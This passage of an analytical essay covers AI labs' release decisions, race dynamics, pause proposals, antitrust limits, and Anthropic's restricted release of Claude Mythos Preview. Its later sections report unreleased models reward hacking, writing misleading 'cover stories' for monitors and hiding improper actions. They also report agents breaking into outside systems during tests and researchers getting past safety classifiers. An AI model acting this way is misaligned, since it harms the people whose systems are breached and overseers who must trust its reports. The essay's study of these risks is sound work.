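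Anthropic held back for a different reason. It wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of deploying it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely.

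OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a June 2026 Reuters investigation carried by Daily Sabah, four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. But in mid-November 2022, they said, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. One of the four recalled that the team suddenly had two weeks to ship it.

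The four sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, at a time when the two companies were open enemies. OpenAI also had its own reasons to launch a chatbot, and several of its employees were already building one. But the account is specific, and it fits the way each lab in the first table behaves when it expects its rival to release. If it is right, the public race could have started at three different times:

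| What Anthropic does | When the race probably starts |
|---|---|
| Releases Claude in summer 2022 | Summer 2022 |
| Holds Claude, but rumours reach OpenAI | 30 November 2022 (what happened) |
| Holds Claude, and OpenAI hears nothing | Perhaps March 2023 |

Amodei estimates that when Anthropic held Claude back instead of releasing it, "probably the world gained a few months", which seems about right. If Anthropic had kept the project secret or never started it, the world might have had up to three and a half more months. The restraint itself probably didn't trigger ChatGPT, because OpenAI reacted to the existence of a rival chatbot and would have had even more reason to hurry if Anthropic had released Claude.

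The restraint did not prevent a race. After ChatGPT's success, Google's management declared a "code red" and sped up its work on Bard, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Two labs' caution was not enough once a third released its model. If three labs each have an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all three hold back is only 51%. With five labs, it falls to 33%.

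Anthropic might have achieved more by telling its rivals what it was doing. A 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treated Claude's delay as a costly signal, an action that reveals someone's intentions because faking it would require a sacrifice. But a signal has to reach the people whose behaviour it is meant to change. Anthropic explained its decision in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. In November 2022 Altman had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot, but he may not have known that it was holding one back.

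Amodei said the delay was "very commercially expensive" and probably cost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. But that lead was not decisive. According to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up, and by late 2025 OpenAI was chasing it after the success of Claude Code. Askell and her colleagues had warned that being first may be worth less than labs assume, since latecomers can learn from the leader's work. A lab that overestimates how much it would lose by waiting will release a model that it could have held back without serious commercial harm.

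Some observers doubted that Anthropic was staying out of the race. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee explaining that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at the very front. The commenter thought Claude had nevertheless been ahead of the best public models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up. Any such policy had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' best models.

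### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

While OpenAI was rushing ChatGPT out, it was taking much longer over GPT-4. It had been preparing the GPT-4 launch since early August 2022 and spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. One reason it gave for taking this long was acceleration risk, including the danger that racing would lower safety standards.

OpenAI recruited forecasters to estimate this risk, choosing them for their record in forecasting competitions rather than their credentials. It asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and that announcing it more quietly than GPT-3 would too.

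OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without the further delay. It demonstrated the model in a live broadcast and offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. Microsoft then confirmed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can easily try a striking new ability. It didn't name ChatGPT as one of those launches, but it had presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and the product became famous within days.

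The forecasts are weaker evidence than they might seem. OpenAI did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so a further six months of delay could have mattered a lot or hardly at all. Forecasters build their track records on questions whose answers become known, but nobody will find out what would have happened if GPT-4 had launched in September 2023. A forecast that delay reduces acceleration also doesn't show that the benefit outweighs what users lose by waiting.

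Still, OpenAI could probably have delayed GPT-4 by six months and kept a shorter lead, since no other company released a model that clearly matched it for about a year. At the time, though, OpenAI did not know how far behind its rivals were. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google was hurrying to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that this ignorance should have made OpenAI more careful, but in the paper's model, teams don't overestimate their rivals.

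Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

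After the open letter failed to bring about a pause, Anthropic adopted a safety policy in September 2023 under which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other labs did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

The blog Live in the Future reconstructs the best argument for the change. In its account, a pause by one company was "structurally useless", so Anthropic gave it up and later proposed a joint pause, once it was strong enough that nobody could dismiss the idea as a complaint from a company that was losing. Anthropic made the proposal in a June essay on recursive self-improvement, which means AI building its own successors. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a proper process for deciding what to do. Everyone might be less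 safe if the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading labs verifiably did the same.

This is a sound argument about the race. In the first table, a lab that holds back alone gets the worst outcome and does not stop its rival's release. A conditional offer avoids that. But the lab gives up nothing until its rivals agree, so they learn less about its intentions from the offer than they did from the old promise.

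The argument is weaker for the danger that the original promise addressed. If Anthropic trained a model that its safeguards could not contain, stopping would prevent any harm that model might do, even if every rival carried on. Stopping might only postpone the harm, since another lab could build a similar model months later. But a few months can be valuable, as Anthropic argued about the first Claude.

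Live in the Future also questions the timing of Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown, which came in the same week that the company filed for a stock market listing and 101 days after it decided that the only pause it controlled was too expensive to keep. The blog acknowledges that this doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can believe that a lone pause is useless even if that belief is also convenient.

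Other critics were blunter. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

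The critics were a varied group and agreed on little else. Singling out Anthropic may also lead other labs to promise less, since a lab that never promises to pause can't be accused of breaking its promise. But public criticism is one of the few penalties for withdrawing a voluntary commitment. In this case the penalty looks small. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading.

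### Proposals to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

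On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He used "alignment" to mean getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI would stop scaling unilaterally when necessary. OpenAI had already briefly paused some of its training.

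Pachocki thought the best argument against slowing down was that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems from other AI, so a lab that stops may leave those systems exposed. He accepted this as a reason to keep building defensive systems but not as an excuse for recklessness.

Meanwhile, his company was speeding up. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI reported the same day that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. People still set the research priorities, and Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI was in a prisoner's dilemma, and Pachocki acknowledged the conflict. He wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it saw no other way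 to stay at the frontier, but that this didn't make acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole.

A week later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from their governments.
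3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. This is hard to reconcile fully with his account of 2022, when Anthropic held back a much weaker model partly to gain time for safety.

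Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other labs. In October it announced that it had given this kind of access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Within weeks, in November, its main rival OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, though it may have had its own reasons. The step is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, which probably explains why it was easier to match. It also addresses the weakness in repeated cooperation, since an evaluator inside a company can see a training run that a competitor can't.

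Slowing down is harder to do alone, because a lab can only give up as much time as it is ahead. Suppose a lab leads by G months and slows to a fraction f of its former speed, while its rivals carry on as before. They draw level after:

G/(1 − f) months

By then the leader has given up G months of progress, however much it slowed. A lab with a three-month lead loses it after six months at half speed, or after a year at three-quarters speed, and either way delays its own progress by three months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, far more than any lab's likely lead. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because rivals learn from the leader's models and would slow down a little too. But it shows why the second and third steps matter so much more than what Anthropic does by itself.

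Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly with the winning company leading the effort. A limit on everyone's speed would help preserve Anthropic's lead, so Anthropic is biased towards one, while companies that are behind are biased against it. Anthropic's bias is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is a bad idea.

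Financial incentives also discourage a slowdown. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. A lab that announced a delay would disappoint its investors. A joint delay could hurt millions of people with pensions and savings in shares, and politicians would notice.

### What the law would have to allow

The two labs in the first table could solve their problem by signing a contract that makes each pay a penalty of 5 if it releases early. Both would then hold. But the contract might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law there, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are among the clearest violations. Courts usually condemn them "per se", meaning without considering whether there was a good reason.

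Felstead explains how the risk depends on the design of a pause. He considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other labs stop developing similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. The scheme comes in several versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Weakness |
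|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Labs can ignore it |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | One lab's failure still restricts another's output |
| Labs sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Courts might condemn it without hearing the safety argument |

Features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also prove an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic, but a lab's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

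The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the risk by publishing guidance on which safety agreements they consider acceptable. They have opened a joint inquiry into guidance for collaborations between competitors. But guidance would leave labs exposed to private lawsuits and to state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to delay new models can also protect old ones from competition and keep prices high. Felstead shares some of this concern. He opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop labs from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

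A better solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Labs that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also change labs' incentives. A lab that released too early would face a penalty and could expect its American rivals to face the same one, so the labs would not have to trust each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest option and the least likely in the near term. Amodei also doubts that legislators will act quickly, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

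An American law would not bind Chinese labs, which are only months behind. Anthropic's conditions for a useful pause therefore include well-resourced labs in several countries, agreement on what starts and ends the pause, someone to settle disputes, and a way for each lab to verify that the others have stopped. Governments would have to negotiate most of this, and then let foreign inspectors examine some of their most valuable companies. Until they do, an American law could safely slow American labs for only about as long as it would take Chinese labs to catch up, unless Chinese labs depend on American models so heavily that they slow down too.

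## What happened when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give the model to selected defenders, who could repair important software before other companies had models with the same abilities. The plan was close to the defender-first policy in Commey's calculation. It is also a better test of withholding than GPT-2, because people can count the flaws that the defenders found and fixed.

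### Who received the model

Project Glasswing had twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud service, and many of the partners had already had access for several weeks.

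Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

Anthropic set no release date. It wanted to offer models this capable to everyone eventually, but said it first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on a weaker model.

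### Why Anthropic could not leave out the dangerous part

Mythos Preview was a general model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding, reasoning and working as an agent. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can usually also see how to break it. Looking for flaws is a typical agent task: the model reads the code, identifies a possible weakness, tests it and uses the result to choose what to try next. Mythos Preview found flaws this way, nearly all of them without human help. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

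The improvement over earlier models was largest in building exploits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic on an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

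Defenders also need to write exploits, because an exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. A version of the model that could find flaws but not exploit them would have produced more false alarms for programmers. Anthropic could decide who used the model and block some requests, but the model had no separate hacking feature to remove.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

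Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Volunteers maintain many of these, and fixes came much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
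| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

(The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.)

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three a day. Amdahl's law applies again here. AI made the search much faster, so most of the time went to people's work on each flaw. For most of the serious flaws, a security firm or Anthropic's staff reproduce the problem, judge how bad it is, check that nobody has fixed it and write a report. The maintainers then need an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

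The number of fixes is low partly because of how Anthropic counts. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Also, 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. On the other hand, not all users will have installed the fixes.

The seriousness of the flaws is also in doubt. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers about five months into the project. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic had already reported in May that independent reviewers confirmed about 91% of the flaws Mythos Preview rated as serious were real, but agreed that they were serious in only 62% of cases. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also noticed that Anthropic's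 dashboard counted 421 fixes while its detailed ledger listed 202.

Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. These may have been easier to fix or less serious than the open-source flaws, but the comparison suggests that having the time and authority to change the code mattered more than having the strongest model.

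### How large was the jump?

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached different conclusions about each.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons showed the two models as nearly equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on some tests.

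The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it, and its other reports were false alarms or ordinary bugs. The model did seem better at telling real flaws from false ones, which saves maintainers time.

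This strengthens the case for restricting the model and weakens the case for Glasswing. Attackers would have gained a new ability to build exploits, while defenders could have done much of their searching with models that anyone could buy.

### Publicity and unequal access

Bruce Schneier, the security expert, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic had released too few details. Epoch AI's review does not rule out his claim about finding flaws, but it contradicts any suggestion that the model was ordinary, because the largest gain was in exploiting flaws, which Schneier did not discuss. Willison, a programmer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he supported the restriction. He thought it reasonable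 to give trusted teams more time because maintainers of Linux and curl had recently begun to receive many correct AI-written security reports.

Anthropic lost sales by withholding the model, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But it may have lost fewer than it seems, because it might not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone in April. When it released a similar model in June, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because capacity was short.

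A related complaint was that the public had to trust Anthropic. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. But a few outsiders could, including AISI. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", and academic tests supported this finding. These tests answer the charge that Anthropic invented the results, but researchers whom Anthropic left out still could not look for weaknesses that the chosen testers had missed.

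Critics also objected to who benefited. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from an American policy institute, described a programme limited to "a few major technology companies". That description leaves out the 40 other organisations, but large firms did get help with their own products first. This made sense because one fix to a popular browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and industries such as water, power and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

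Small maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic scanned many of their projects for them. But maintainers who ask for fewer reports need help fixing flaws more than they need another way to find them. Anthropic donated $4 for every $100 of credits it offered. In June the company said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, but it would have helped to put more of the money into fixes from the start.

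### Rivals caught up at different speeds

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic had estimated that another company would release a comparable model in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. Epoch AI later found a larger gap between the two models in exploitation, so Anthropic's estimate was less wrong than it first seemed, but a close substitute still arrived far sooner than six months.

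OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards on hacking, and gave vetted security staff a version that refused less. Neowin, a technology news site, contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, noting that OpenAI had opened an earlier security model to thousands of developers. On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a more specialised version for a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that this group was responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and that a source put the model roughly on a par with Mythos.

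| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with limits on hacking |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with limits on hacking |
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone who could run the weights |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners, with weights to follow |

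The two GLM models came from China's Zhipu AI. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly as good as Claude Mythos at finding particular kinds of flaws, but on broader tests AISI found it closer to Claude models from the previous November and February. GLM-5.3 was a more serious substitute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 came behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Zhipu tested on building exploits.

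Zhipu copied part of the Glasswing plan. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But maintainers need an average of two weeks to fix one serious flaw, which is as long as the whole delay.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners could switch to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable 5's limits on hacking.

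Classifiers like those in Claude Code's auto mode check Fable 5 sessions for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs. If they find one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A customer could have Fable 5 build a website overnight, but would get Opus 4.8 if the work turned to exploiting a flaw in the site.

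Anthropic set the classifiers to intercept many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who tricked the classifiers slightly would still get only harmless answers. To defeat them completely, an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

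The timing of Fable 5's release is hard to explain entirely on safety grounds. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" them, and a week later it released Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. A manager at Anthropic told her that the company released the model then mainly because it had become more confident in the safeguards.

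Anthropic could have lacked the necessary safeguards when it said so on 2 June and still had them ready seven days later. It had been testing them for weeks and had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch. The 2 June post also said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic accepted more blocked requests so that it could release the model sooner. Still, announcing the safeguards a week after telling the public it lacked them makes the company's next warning less believable.

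### Governments step in

The American government had taken an interest in who could use Mythos Preview from the start. In late April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers can offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

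On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the government banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

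Anthropic argued that the model added little risk because every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the ban prevented very little harm. It also left defenders without their strongest model for at least two weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government did not publish its reasoning in detail, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

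The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries relied on.

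The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for attacks. Lawfare, an American national security publication, interpreted this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. It agreed, because open-weight models had improved so much.

### Did the delay work?

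Defenders' head start lasted longer than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, because Anthropic released most of the model's abilities in June but kept restricting its hacking skills. Attackers who couldn't get past the safeguards had to wait nearly five months for a comparable model with weak safeguards or none. In October Anthropic replaced the single restricted group with three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, in which it considers applicants' identity, their intended use and how much they could help other defenders.

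The head start helped large organisations that could fix their own software. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks, and other partners sped up their updates. They might have found many of the same flaws with public models, but Glasswing gave them money, attention and a reason to hurry.

The time before Fable 5's release was much too short for open-source software. By convention, researchers wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. For a flaw found on 7 April, that period would have ended on 6 July, four weeks after the release. Even if all 629 fixes known by November were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months. Commey's formula would have predicted about 59% by then, assuming that defenders need six months on average and nobody interferes.

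Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. GPT-5.5 went on public sale in April without causing a catastrophe, but it had safeguards and was worse at building exploits, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have been safe to release. Anthropic was right to wait until it had safeguards. Ordinary customers lost little, since they went without a better model for about two months and could buy GPT-5.5 instead. Anthropic's larger claim, that defenders could use the time to get ahead of attackers, came true for some of the richest software makers. But thousands of flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 arrived.

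## Is a model safe if it stays inside the company?

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing because outsiders might misuse a powerful model. By November 2026, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI also worried about what their newest models might do on their own. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release the stronger models safely.

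The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and a third group wanted them to stop training new models.

Their doubts have two technical causes. First, more capable models are better at reward hacking, or cheating on the tests that training rewards them for passing. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes leave their reasoning out or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. One researcher said that once models are smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

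The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know how many people "many" refers to. But OpenAI's chief executive had already said something similar on the record. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI was then slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework. OpenAI has since released Astra models, so a model that raises such doubts may still be released later.

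In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how its own staff use a model. It added that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security.

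Anthropic's reply is correct, though it is an argument for more care inside the company and not for releasing the model. Internal use and a halt to training prevent different things:

| Danger | If the lab keeps the model internal | If the lab stops training stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders misuse the model | Mostly prevented, barring theft | Prevented for models it never builds |
| The model does harm while working for the lab | Remains | Remains for existing models |
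| A model does harm during training or testing | Remains | Mostly prevented |
| A rival builds a similar model | Remains | Remains |

### The lab's own agents

A lab that withholds a model usually still uses it as an agent. While about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that its own staff used the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and other agent work. The company did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. But it had seen the model take improper actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, actively hide what it was doing.

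In August, Anthropic described a stronger system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used it heavily too, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell, so the decision does not show that it thought Model 2 was too dangerous for the public.

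The lab may gain more than any customer from using its best model as an agent. A former lab researcher, interviewed for a study of what AI researchers expect, estimated that a model using $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If customers would pay $300,000 for the same computing, the lab would gain more than three times as much by using the model for its own research. The lab also has the engineers to build good scaffolds and doesn't need approval to use the model.

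Human review is as much of a bottleneck for a lab as for an insurer. A professor in the same study predicted that once AI can carry out whole research projects, companies will try to remove the people "by all means". But a lab has more to lose from a bad decision. In its risk report, Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might alter the results of safety research. If that happened, the company might trust the next model because of a false result, which a reviewer would find much harder to notice than an incorrect refund.

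### Accidents during tests

Several unreleased models have gained access to outside organisations' systems. Mills reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. One of the models was a research model that Anthropic never intended for general release.

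The tests were hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so the break-ins are weak evidence that it wanted to attack anyone. They are better evidence about whether keeping a model private makes it safe, because the models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, as is standard for such tests. Without those safeguards, a model inside the lab can be more dangerous than the public version.

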